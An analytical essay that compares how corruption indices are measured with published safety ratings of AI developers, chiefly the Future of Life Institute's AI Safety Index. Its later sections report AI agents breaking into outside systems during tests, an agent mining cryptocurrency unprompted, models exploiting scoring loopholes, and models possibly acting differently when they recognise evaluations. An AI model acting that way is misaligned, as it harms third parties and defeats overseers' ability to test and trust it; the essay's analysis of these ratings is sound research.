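where V is her uncertainty about the country, expressed as a variance, and S is the variance of individual experiences around the national level. If V is 1 and S is 9, the weight is 0.1. This is sensible for one person, because a year without a bribe demand reveals little about the whole country. But if everyone reasons this way, the average perception also moves only a tenth of the way from the old belief towards the truth, even though the population as a whole has more than enough information to know the truth. If the old belief came from a published score, carry-over would persist without anyone making a mistake in reasoning.

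Donchev and Ujhelyi also found that perceptions followed the total number of corrupt acts as well as the share of people affected, which makes large countries look worse. The indices responded less to differences in bribery among very corrupt countries than among cleaner ones, so a government that cut the share of people facing bribe demands from 35 to 25 per cent might see little change in its score.

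### A larger sample and a more favourable result

Gutmann, Padovano and Voigt (2019), in *Perception vs. Experience*, compared the same people's perceptions and experiences of corruption. They used data from Transparency International's Global Corruption Barometer, a household survey, covering 184,018 respondents in 109 countries between 2006 and 2016. Each respondent, or someone in their household, had dealt with a public body in the past year. Without this condition, people who avoid corrupt offices would count as having had no trouble with bribes.

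Within a given country and year, respondents whose household had paid a bribe rated corruption 4.6 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, than those whose household had not. Additional bribes hardly changed their answers. Some national averages are far from what experience alone would predict. In the United States, 3 per cent of respondents reported a bribe and perceived corruption averaged 61, while in Rwanda 50 per cent reported one and the average was 44.

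A free press may explain part of such differences. At the same level of experience of corruption, an increase of one standard deviation in media freedom raised perceived corruption by about 4.6 points, as much as paying a bribe did. Gutmann and colleagues discuss this as a bias relative to experience, but journalists may be reporting real corruption that people couldn't have encountered themselves. People in countries without a free press may also be afraid to criticise the authorities to an interviewer.

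Economic growth had the opposite effect, with each additional percentage point lowering perceived corruption by about half a point at the same level of experience with corruption. This supports Kurtz and Schrank's suspicion of a halo effect in the WGI, although the evidence is about the general public's perceptions, not those of the experts behind the index.

The studies differ on which people see more corruption. In Java, men and better-educated villagers were more suspicious of the same road than their neighbours were. In the larger survey, women perceived slightly more corruption than men, and education had no clear effect. An index therefore can't use a standard correction for its raters' age, sex or education, because a correction that works in one country could make the error worse in another.

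In Europe, the measures agree much better. Charron (2015), in *Do corruption measures have a perception problem?*, surveyed 85,000 people in 24 European countries and found that reported experience, citizens' perceptions and experts' perceptions were highly consistent, and that outside factors had little influence on perceptions. He concludes that critics may have overstated the problem.

Gutmann and colleagues object that Charron did not check whether respondents had dealt with the authorities in question, and that he averaged their answers by region and country before comparing them. Averages can agree closely even if people who paid bribes think much the same as their neighbours. But experts rate countries, not individuals, so agreement between averages is what matters for an index. The European result also fits Donchev and Ujhelyi's finding that the indices distinguish better among cleaner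 countries. Europe has many resident experts and, in most places, a free press, so perceptions there may be more accurate than in the African capitals.

### Corruption that households never see

Measures of petty bribery can't be used to check expert ratings of high-level corruption. A minister who takes a share of a dam contract may need only a handful of accomplices, and a survey of 1,000 households will almost certainly miss them all, even if everyone answers honestly. If experts rate a country badly although few of its citizens pay bribes, the experts may be wrong, or they may know of corruption among its ministers. The studies of experience surveys can't rule out the second possibility, and Razafindrakoto and Roubaud deliberately exclude high-level corruption from theirs.

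Public contracts provide one way to look for it. Mihály Fazekas and Gábor Kocsis searched records of more than 2.8 million contracts from 28 European countries between 2009 and 2014 for *red flags*, which are signs that officials may have restricted competition to favour a particular bidder. For instance, a ministry might give firms only a few days to prepare bids for a road that dozens of firms could build, so that only the firm it had warned in advance has time to bid. Fazekas and Kocsis used single-bidder contracts in normally competitive markets as one measure and combined several red flags into another.

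A tender can attract a single bid without any corruption. A small country may have only one firm that can repair a certain type of scanner, and a short deadline may reflect an emergency. The records also leave out contracts that officials never published, so a government that hides its worst deals may look cleaner than one that publishes everything. Once single bids attract attention, a favoured firm can ask a friend to submit a second, more expensive bid, which removes the red flag but not the corruption. Officials in Java adapted in a similar way, stealing by misstating quantities when villagers could check prices.

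Country averages of these measures broadly agree with established corruption indices, which Fazekas and Kocsis take as support for their method. That agreement can't also serve as independent proof that the indices are right. Their checks on individual contracts are more useful for that purpose because they don't depend on anyone's perception of a country.

Laarni Escresa and Lucio Picci counted bribery cases that authorities outside the bribed official's country had pursued, and compared them with that country's trade. They avoided relying on domestic trials because the number of trials depends partly on how good a country's prosecutors are. Suppose American firms sell the same amount to countries A and B, and American authorities uncover 12 cases involving officials in A and 3 in B. The measure would show about four times as much corruption in A, no matter how lenient the courts in either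 country are.

This comparison works if foreign authorities are equally likely to uncover a bribe in either country. But one country may share bank records more readily, or investigators may look harder at firms that do business in places with a reputation for corruption. If reputation does attract scrutiny, a low CPI score could lead to more investigations and make the supposedly independent measure agree with it. Foreign bribery cases are also rare, often take years to resolve and involve only foreign companies, so they miss bribes paid by local firms, such as a builder bribing a mayor.

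### How strictly each expert uses the scale

Two experts can agree about the facts and still give different scores because one is stricter. *Anchoring vignettes* are short fictional cases that reveal how strict each expert is. Every expert rates the same case, so differences in their ratings can't come from different knowledge of a country.

Suppose Anna rates Country M at 55 and Boris rates Country N at 45, where higher means cleaner, so M appears less corrupt. Both then read about an invented country where customs officers demand a bribe for one shipment in ten and courts punish some of those caught. Anna gives it 65 and Boris gives it 40. Anna therefore thinks M is more corrupt than the invented country, while Boris thinks N is less corrupt than it. If the experts are right about the facts, N is less corrupt than M, and the original scores put the countries in the wrong order.

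Gary King and colleagues found a reversal of this kind in a 2004 article on survey methods. People in China reported having more say in government than people in Mexico did, but the order reversed once the researchers used vignettes to adjust for differences in how each group understood the scale.

The method assumes that all experts understand the fictional case in the same way and judge it as strictly as they would a real country. Olken points out that it is also limited because fear of retaliation may make people reluctant to report real corruption but not to criticise an invented country. He instead compared each villager's answer about the road with their answer about the president.

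Vignettes also can't detect false beliefs about a country, since the fictional case supplies all the facts. If Anna thinks M is corrupt only because she remembers last year's score, her answer about the invented country won't reveal it. Vignettes are more useful for checking whether standards change over time. If the same experts gave an identical case 65 one year and 55 ten years later, a 10-point fall in their ratings of real countries over the same period could be due entirely to stricter standards.

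### The dispute over democratic decline

Political scientists have had a similar argument about democracy. Ratings from V-Dem and Freedom House, which rely on expert judgement, show a worldwide decline over the past decade or so. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng compared such ratings with indicators that need little judgement, such as how often incumbents lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline in the latter. One possible explanation is that news about threats to democracy had made experts more pessimistic, so they rated similar conditions more harshly.

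Rulers may also have switched to methods that are harder to count, such as putting friends in charge of television stations instead of stuffing ballot boxes. Little and Meng answer that leaders who tilt the contest in their favour should win more often, and they found no clear evidence of this. That is a good argument where the aim is to stay in office, but it is weaker where an incumbent would have lost without the new methods, because an unchanged rate of victory could then hide a less fair contest. Little and Meng accept that democracy may have declined only in ways that require judgement to detect, but say that existing evidence doesn't show that it has.

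Carl Henrik Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that the objective indicators cover too little of what democracy means. Counting incumbents' defeats, for example, misses pressure on judges and journalists. The researchers also examined V-Dem's own data and found little evidence that growing pessimism among experts had produced the decline.

Daniel Weitzel and colleagues, some of whom also work on V-Dem, tried to combine the two kinds of evidence. They trained a statistical model to predict democracy ratings from easily observable facts, then used its predictions in place of the ratings. The predicted scores also declined, but later and less than some of the original ratings. Freedom House's ratings departed most from the observable facts. Weitzel and colleagues concluded that the average level of democracy had stayed flat or fallen modestly.

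This method removes pessimism unrelated to observable events, but a model trained on the past will underestimate the decline if rulers have learned to weaken democracy while keeping the observable facts unchanged. On balance, the exchange makes a large worldwide collapse look unlikely and a modest decline plausible. Experts who read in published ratings each year that democracy is in decline could become stricter, but nobody in this exchange separated that effect from the influence of other news.

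### What repeated measurement could separate

An independent measure is most useful if researchers repeat it. In the linear model with w = 0.5, b = 0.2, q0 = 50 and a presentational response of 8, a country that starts with a rating of 40 has ratings of 53 and then 60.8 in the next two years. The ratings alone can't reveal why they rose. Suppose that exact audits find conditions of 58 and 60.6 in those years. The two equations for the ratings are then

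53 = (1 − w) × (58 + g) + 40w

60.8 = (1 − w) × (60.6 + g) + 53w,

and their only solution is w = 0.5 and g = 8. The audits also give the real response. Conditions improved by 2.6 points after the published rating had risen by 13, so b = 2.6 ÷ 13 = 0.2, provided that nothing else changed conditions.

Small errors can greatly change the results of this calculation. If the first audit found 60 instead of 58, the same equations would give w = 0.58, g = 11 and b = 0.05, so a 2-point error would hide three-quarters of the real response. Any halo effect would also be included in g, because the model has no separate term for it. For reliable estimates, researchers would need data from many countries and, ideally, a natural experiment that changed some of the ratings.

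A method in the table can isolate the real response to a rating only if it covers conditions before and after a rating change that those conditions did not cause.

| Method | What it measures | Which route it can isolate | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical audits | Money that materials, prices and wages can't account for | Real response; with accurate repeated audits, also presentation and carry-over | They cover few activities, and officials may steal elsewhere |
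| Experience surveys | Bribes that people say they paid or that officials asked them for | Real response in petty bribery | People conceal bribes, and households don't see high-level corruption |
| Mirror surveys of experts | The gap between experts' estimates and households' answers | None alone; carry-over if researchers hide published scores from some experts | Households' answers may be wrong, and a shared impression can look like carry-over |
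| Procurement red flags | Signs of restricted competition for public contracts | Real response in contracting, until officials learn to avoid the flags | Innocent causes, unpublished contracts and fake competing bids |
| Foreign enforcement cases | Bribes by foreign firms that outside authorities uncover | Real response, but only over many years | Cases are few and slow, and a country's reputation may attract investigators |
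| Objective democracy indicators | Countable events, such as incumbents' defeats | Real response in the events counted | They miss subtle methods of control |
| Anchoring vignettes | How strictly each expert uses the scale | None; they remove differences in strictness that could resemble a response | They can't detect false beliefs about real countries |

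## Published ratings of AI developers' safety practices

Companies that build advanced AI systems decide largely in private how to test a new model and what to do if it turns out to be dangerous. Outsiders see technical reports, published policies, leaked documents and news stories. Several organisations use this evidence to rate the companies, much as risk analysts rate countries for corruption.

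The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is one of the broadest of these ratings. FLI is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies. The fourth edition, FLI's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July 2026 and grades nine companies. FLI publishes the index twice a year, but in early December 2026 the July edition was still the latest listed on its home page.

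### How reviewers arrive at a grade

FLI's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. A safety framework is a company's plan for recognising dangerous abilities in a model and responding to them. Existential safety means preparing for AI systems that could match or exceed human abilities and escape control. Most of the evidence is public, but FLI also sends each company a survey of about 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. FLI stopped collecting evidence for the July edition on 3 June.

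Seven reviewers then graded the companies. Six are academics who work on AI or its governance, and the seventh founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched her expertise, gave every company one letter per domain, and could weight the indicators within a domain as she liked. The grading sheets describe each letter in absolute terms. In information sharing, for example, an A requires detailed, verifiable disclosures and public support for stronger safety standards.

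FLI converts the letter grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. If a reviewer weighted all indicators in a domain equally, each of the four existential safety indicators would count for 1/24 of her overall judgement, and each of the ten information sharing indicators for 1/60. FLI keeps individual grades confidential and doesn't report standard errors for the scores, so readers can't tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

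### Grades since 2024

The table shows the overall grades from all four editions and the numerical scores from the last two. The December scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
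| Meta | F | D | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− | D | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| *Number of indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |

The July 2026 report gives OpenAI a C on the scorecard but a C+ in the text on the results. The C is correct because OpenAI scored below 2.3, where a C+ starts. OpenAI's grade dropped because its score fell by 0.03 points, just as Ukraine gained a whole point in the Corruption Perceptions Index from a rise of about 0.4.

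Changes to the index make comparisons over longer periods unreliable. FLI has added companies and changed the number of indicators in every edition. In July 2026 it added two indicators on current harms, one for major incidents and one for military use, and Robert Trager of Oxford joined the panel.

Even the last two editions are hard to compare. The eight companies in both lost 0.16 points on average. Compared with the domain grades in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), four of the eight improved on current harms and only two did worse, so the new indicators are unlikely to explain the drop. The falls were mostly in risk assessment and governance, where the number of indicators stayed the same. Z.ai's governance grade fell from D to F, although three of the four indicators in that domain concern whistleblowing and Z.ai said in the survey that its whistleblowing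 policy had not changed since the previous year. Its company structure may have counted against it, but stricter reviewers are at least as likely an explanation.

Scores in the two editions correlate at 0.96 across the eight companies, mostly because of the wide gap between the top three and the rest rather than carry-over. Among the other five companies, the correlation is only about 0.14, although their December scores were so close that small changes could reorder them. Practices at the top three may also have changed little in seven months.

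Earlier grades could still carry over into new ones under this procedure. Most reviewers had served on the previous panel, and the evidence sheets reprint older material under headings such as "Recap from Winter 2025". These recaps help reviewers remember relevant facts, but they also remind returning reviewers why they gave their earlier grades.

### How the index invites a response

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wants companies to react to its index. In 2024 its president, Max Tegmark, said that the purpose was "not to shame anybody", as quoted in the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In the two-page summary of the July 2026 edition, FLI writes that comparing companies creates "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

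The pressure may be weaker for top-ranked companies, which can get favorable coverage and publicize their rank even with a poor grade, such as a C+. Digital Journal's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), for example, introduces the results by saying that Anthropic scored highest.

On the index's website, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also advises each company on how to "improve their future scores with relatively modest effort". Some of the recommended steps are small, such as publishing a whistleblowing policy, but others would be expensive, such as building a substantial safety team at xAI. The World Bank sold governments similar advice on a ranking it produced. FLI avoids that conflict of interest by publishing its advice, but a company can still choose the items that improve its grade with the least effort.

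Two of the ten indicators on information sharing depend directly on how a company deals with FLI's own projects. One records whether the company answered FLI's survey, and the other whether it endorsed a statement that FLI promoted in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The head of a careful company could still think this ban is a mistake.

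Under equal weights, moving from an F to an A on the survey indicator would raise a company's overall score by only 0.07 points. A gain of that size would have restored OpenAI's C+ if the company had not already answered the survey. The survey probably matters more as a source of evidence. Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, have used it to describe whistleblowing arrangements that they don't publish in full.

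The five companies that answered the latest survey ranked above the four that didn't. Meta answered this time and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI didn't answer, for the first time since the index began, and fell from fourth to seventh, and its governance grade dropped from D to F. Reviewers may have had too little evidence without xAI's answers, or its silence may be a sign that the company had become less interested in safety. Answering doesn't guarantee a much better score, since Z.ai finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't answer.

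FLI says it can't verify individual companies' claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". A company could therefore give a false answer that makes its practices look safer than they are, and reviewers might never detect it. Reviewers do look for conflicting evidence, however. For example, they found Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

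Auditors with access to companies' internal records could check more of these claims. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's SI Force, which deals with advanced AI, gave developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. These audits would help the index only if the auditors published enough of their findings.

### Mistral's objection

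Mistral, the French company that came last, objects that the index's framework doesn't suit open models, which anyone can download and run. The objection is fair for some of the evidence. For instance, FLI asks companies whether they can quickly withdraw a model and return to an earlier version. A company can do this with a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

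Releasing open models doesn't explain all of Mistral's results. Mistral neither published a safety framework nor answered the survey, though a company with open models can do both. Z.ai, which also releases open models, answered the survey. Mistral's models also did poorly on standard safety tests, and reviewers criticised its leaders for dismissing the most serious risks.

Low grades for open developers could also reflect a real difference in risk, since users can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model and the developer can't stop them. The fairest check would be to compare open and closed developers only on indicators that openness doesn't affect. Outsiders can't make this comparison with the reviewers' judgements because FLI doesn't publish grades for individual indicators.

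Chinese companies are similarly difficult to rate. They make fewer voluntary commitments than American ones, partly because they deal with regulators through binding rules, official standards and drafts of future laws. FLI therefore gives reviewers a summary of the Chinese system. This can reduce misunderstandings, but reviewers still have to decide how much credit a company deserves for following mandatory rules.

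### Ratings by Stanford and SaferAI

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower than FLI's index. Researchers at Stanford and other universities score how much companies disclose about their main models, including the training data, computing power and effects after release. A company that starts to disclose more has changed what this index measures, so its higher score reflects a real response. In FLI's index, the same disclosure is partly evidence of how carefully the company works.

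The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). In 2023 the researchers gathered public information on ten companies themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and the 14 that did disclosed some information for the first time. This is good evidence that an index can make companies disclose more, at least when the researchers ask them directly. Some of the rise may also have come from the change in participants, since companies willing to write a report were probably more open already.

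The fall in 2025 doesn't show that the effect wore off, because the researchers also added indicators on data, usage and monitoring, scored companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, and compiled information themselves for companies that sent no report. The two lowest scorers of the 13 companies, xAI and Midjourney, got 14 points each. The other 11 averaged about 45, so the two account for only about a quarter of the fall. Finding out how much of the rest came from stricter questions and how much from less disclosure would require comparing the same companies' scores on the indicators that both editions share.

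IBM scored 95 in 2025, so a high score was possible under the new criteria. Exame also reports that signatories of the European Union's code of practice for AI tended to score slightly higher. The code may have led them to disclose more, or companies that already disclosed more may have been more willing to sign.

SaferAI, a non-profit specialising in risk management, rates only companies' safety frameworks. It examines how each company identifies risks, sets limits, reduces risks and assigns responsibility for decisions. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic scored 35 per cent, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18, and SaferAI considered all five weak. It updated the ratings in July 2026.

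The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) grades for safety frameworks put the same five companies in nearly the same order as SaferAI's ratings, with only Meta and Google DeepMind changing places. FLI's reviewers set their own grades, but FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and draws on evidence that SaferAI supplied, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. For technical safety research, FLI also uses a list from AI Lab Watch, another project that rates AI companies, and adds newer work. If either project overlooks or misreads a document, FLI's reviewers may repeat the mistake. The Corruption Perceptions Index and the World Bank's governance indicators have the same weakness, because they share some sources.

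### What companies changed between editions

Companies made several changes that FLI had asked for. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the index with a fully public whistleblowing policy. By July 2026, Anthropic had published one too, and a February 2026 update gave its employees more ways to report a concern. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also revised their safety frameworks in the first half of 2026. The table shows the date of each company's latest framework and its grade in that domain.

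| Company | Date of latest framework | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | April 2026 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | April 2026 | C+ | C |
| Meta | April 2026 | D+ | C− |
| xAI | August 2025 | D+ | D |

Meta's grade rose, and its new framework covers the danger of losing control of an AI system. But Meta had also reorganised its AI leadership in 2025, and reviewers linked the company's greater interest in extreme risks to the reorganisation. xAI's grade fell although its framework had not changed.

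New laws are a more obvious reason for these changes than a grade. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) itself says that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as deadlines under American and European rules approached. Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law on advanced AI and the EU's AI Act. Meta told FLI that it was preparing a way for employees to report "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, a phrase that closely follows the California law.

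Companies moved against FLI's wishes on pausing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all made some commitment to stop if a model became too dangerous, and all four have weakened or dropped it. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have replaced it with a durable one.

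In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with a weaker commitment to consider pausing. One reviewer for FLI's index wrote that this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B−, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. Reviewers seem to have given more weight to the framework's detailed thresholds and its provision for outside review. That may be a fair judgement of the whole document, but it means the company could abandon one of the commitments FLI cared about most without its grade falling. Google DeepMind's grade for its framework fell from C+ to C after a similar change.

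No company is known to have said that it changed a safety practice because of its grade. FLI doesn't credit the index with any of the changes in its list of companies' progress either. By contrast, officials in Indonesia and India openly linked reforms to the World Bank's Doing Business ranking. AI companies may be less willing to admit that an outside critic influenced them, so their silence is weak evidence that the index had no effect.

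Companies' clearest response to the index is taking part in its survey, because the survey wouldn't exist without the index. In *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (December 2025) called five companies' participation "a win for transparency". FLI publishes the answers in full, so the public now has information about internal testing and whistleblowing that companies had not always released elsewhere. It is much less clear whether the companies became more careful as a result.

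### Grades and the intrusions of 2026

In mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed that their AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) had entered computer systems without permission. These four companies have the four highest grades in the July index. If the nine companies were ranked at random, there would be a 1 in 126 chance of these four taking the top four places. Taken at face value, the incidents suggest that the index ranks less safe companies above safer ones.

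The details make this reading doubtful. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities at the time. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Anadolu Agency reported later that month that Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April.

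FLI stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The attack on Hugging Face came after that, and reviewers couldn't have known about Anthropic's earlier intrusions because the company had not yet disclosed them. A new edition could lower both companies' grades even if their current precautions are better than those they had in April.

The number of incidents that the public hears about is roughly

recorded incidents = n × p × d × s,

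where n is the number of times agents have an opportunity to break into a system, p is the probability that they do so, d is the probability that someone notices and traces it to the company, and s is the probability that someone then makes it public. Only p says much about how safely the agents behave, and even p depends on their skill as well as their restraint, since a weak agent may try to break in and fail.

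Suppose company A runs 1,000 tests and its agents break out in 1 per cent of them. It notices 80 per cent of the breakouts and discloses all of those, so the public hears of 8 incidents. Company B runs 100 tests and its agents break out in 5 per cent of them. It notices 40 per cent of the breakouts and discloses half of those, so the public hears of 1. A appears eight times worse, even though B's agents are five times as likely to break out.

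Companies with high grades in risk assessment are likely to resemble A, because FLI rewards extensive testing of dangerous abilities. OpenAI led that domain in the July index, partly because it ran a broad range of tests. One of its tests led to the attack on Hugging Face a few days after publication. Reviewers found almost nothing to assess at several lower-ranked companies. A company that never tests its agents' hacking skills can't have an accident during such a test, although its customers may discover the same weakness later.

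Earlier cases also show that whether the public learns of an incident depends heavily on who notices it. During training, Alibaba's ROME agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to do either. Alibaba's firewall, not the research team, caught the activity, and the public learned of it because the researchers described it in a paper. DeepSeek left a database with more than a million records exposed on the open internet. Outside security researchers found it and made the leak public, but DeepSeek never replied to them.

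The intrusions are also less at odds with the index's grades for existential safety, the relevant domain, than with its overall ranking. This domain includes an indicator on how companies monitor and control models during internal use. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind a D and Meta an F. The Future of Life Institute also reported that OpenAI finished external testing only after a period of broad internal use, which left the risks of that period largely unexamined. Its reviewers had therefore identified a weakness close to the one that allowed the attack, but a reader who saw only that OpenAI came second overall would have missed it.

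Standard tests avoid the problem of disclosure because the tester runs the same test on every company's models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that in December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker covering 17 models. In one test, models could get a good score by exploiting a loophole instead of doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8 per cent of the time and two of Anthropic's models did it 4.1 per cent of the time. The figures were 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

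OpenAI and Anthropic did far better than xAI, as the index's overall grades would suggest, but Google DeepMind did worse than xAI despite having a much better grade. On another test, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in material the AI was processing, two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts only 2.3 and 2.5 per cent of the time. A company's rank therefore depends heavily on which of its models is tested and what the test measures. Open models were generally worse at resisting manipulation, which supports the view that an unsuitable framework is not the only reason FLI gave their developers low grades.

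These tests measure how finished models behave, while FLI mainly grades how companies manage risk. A model may do better or worse on the tests than its developer's risk management would suggest, because of luck or an unexpected flaw. The tracker also covers models released after FLI collected its evidence. A fairer comparison would use the models that companies had on sale in June 2026 and check whether companies with better grades had models that behaved better across many tests.

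## How feedback would affect AI safety ratings, and how to measure it

Predictions about how AI companies will react to safety grades are mostly inferred from research on other published ratings, such as corruption indices, credit ratings and university rankings. AI companies may behave differently because there are only a few leading ones, their products change every few months, and new safety laws are starting to apply to them at the same time as the grades.

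### Better practice or complacency

A poor grade is most likely to improve safety at companies that can improve cheaply or that regulators already watch, because the poorly rated companies in Chatterji and Toffel's study cut their toxic emissions most under those conditions. For example, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommends that OpenAI evaluate the risks of using a new model internally before broad internal use begins, rather than afterwards. This would delay the company's own use of the model but wouldn't require new science.

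A poor grade could also make a company less safe. Safety researchers may prefer to work for a company with a good reputation, so an F could make it harder to hire the people who would fix the problems. For example, FLI's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and a failing grade could make one harder to recruit.

Ranking first could make a company complacent. Anthropic has come first in every edition, and its last three scores were 2.64, 2.67 and 2.66. The scores could be flat because coming first removed the pressure to improve, or because Anthropic improved while its reviewers became stricter.

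In the linear model, shame and complacency both make b negative, while the effect on hiring makes it positive. An estimate of b averaged over all nine companies could therefore be close to zero even if the grades strongly affected some of them.

### What a company can gain from documents

A company can raise many of its grades without changing how it builds or tests its models. The table sorts the 37 indicators by what a company would have to do to improve on each, judging by the definitions in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

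| Domain | A document, signature or public statement can be enough | A document helps, but conduct counts too | Needs different conduct, a different model or an outside party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Current harms | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential safety | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Governance and accountability | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Information sharing | 9 | 1 | 0 |
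| *All indicators* | 17 | 6 | 14 |
| *Share of the overall score, with equal weights in each domain* | 47% | 14% | 39% |

All four indicators on safety frameworks are in the first column because reviewers judge the published text. The last column includes four benchmarks of model behaviour, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, and how the company has treated employees who raise concerns.

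Some indicators are hard to assign to a single column. A framework can describe rules that staff actually follow, and a company can only publish safety research that someone has done. Moving all four framework indicators to the middle column would cut the first column's share of the score from 47 to 30 per cent, which is still large.

xAI's latest grades show how much this could matter. The company scored 0.65 overall, which is an F, with a D in both safety frameworks and information sharing. Suppose it published a new framework with a named risk officer and a committee that could block a release. Suppose it also answered FLI's survey and published a fuller description of how its models should behave. If the reviewers then raised both domains from D to C, each would gain one point. The overall score is the average of six domains, so it would rise by 2 ÷ 6 = 0.33, to 0.98. Alibaba Cloud got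 a D− for exactly that score in December 2025. xAI would no longer be failing, even if the new committee never met.

xAI could leave the failing group with much less. The published grades fit a rule in which a score earns the highest letter whose value it reaches, and a D− is normally worth 0.7 on this scale. Moving from D to D+ in a single domain would add 0.05 to the overall score and bring xAI to about 0.70, where rounding could decide the grade.

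Publishing documents can do more than improve a company's presentation. A published description of how a model should behave helps customers who want to know. A published framework can also restrain managers, because employees and journalists can quote it when the company breaks its own rules. This restraint is weak if the company can rewrite the framework, as four of the leading companies did with their promises to pause.

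Tests of the models themselves are harder to influence with documents, but they can also mislead. In the prospectus for its share offering, Anthropic warns that "[p]otential model awareness of our evaluation efforts creates a significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety, according to Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. If a model recognises a test and behaves more carefully than it does for customers, that is a presentational response that nobody at the company planned.

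### How strong carry-over could be

Most of FLI's reviewers know how they graded a company last time. For some companies, the published scores put an upper limit on how much weight reviewers give those earlier grades, but we can't work out the actual weight from the scores.

DeepSeek scored 0.37 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025), then 1.02 in December 2025 and 0.47 in July 2026. In the linear model, its July 2026 score would be

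0.47 = (1 − w) × fresh judgement + w × 1.02.

The fresh judgement can't be below 0, the value of an F, so the old score contributed at most 0.47, and w is at most 0.47 ÷ 1.02, or about 0.46. For xAI, which fell from 1.17 to 0.65, the limit is about 0.56. These limits rule out a panel that mostly repeats its earlier scores, but still allow a good deal of carry-over.

DeepSeek discloses little, yet its score moved far more between editions than those of the three leading companies. This is surprising because reviewers would probably rely most on old grades where they have little new evidence. Each new document may affect the score more when there are few others, or the reviewers may have changed their standards for companies that disclose little.

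Carry-over would slow the gain from xAI's new documents but also make it last longer. With w = 0.4, the score would rise by only 0.6 × 0.33 = 0.20 in the first edition. After it had risen by the full 0.33, the reviewers might find out that the committee never met and stop giving credit for the documents. In the next edition, a gain of 0.4 × 0.33 = 0.13 would remain, enough to keep xAI at a D−.

### Whether investors and customers will react

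In earlier cases, investors reacted most when a rating was hard to miss, when they had few other sources, or when a rule tied their investments to it. The FLI grades get plenty of press coverage, but large investors in AI companies have other sources. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a 335-page public filing. Anyone who reads those risk sections will learn much more about Anthropic than they could from a C+, although the grade makes it easier to compare the company with its rivals.

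The comparison is of limited use to people who trade shares. Google DeepMind is part of Google and xAI belongs to SpaceX, so an investor who wanted to sell xAI because of its F would also have to sell a stake in SpaceX's rocket business.

Customers can switch more easily. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* calls the index more useful for judging how suppliers govern themselves than for ranking their products. This suggests how buyers might use the grades but doesn't show that they do. A procurement contract, insurance policy or fund mandate that named a minimum grade would be better evidence. Whether any of these exist is an open question, and the answer matters more than the amount of press coverage.

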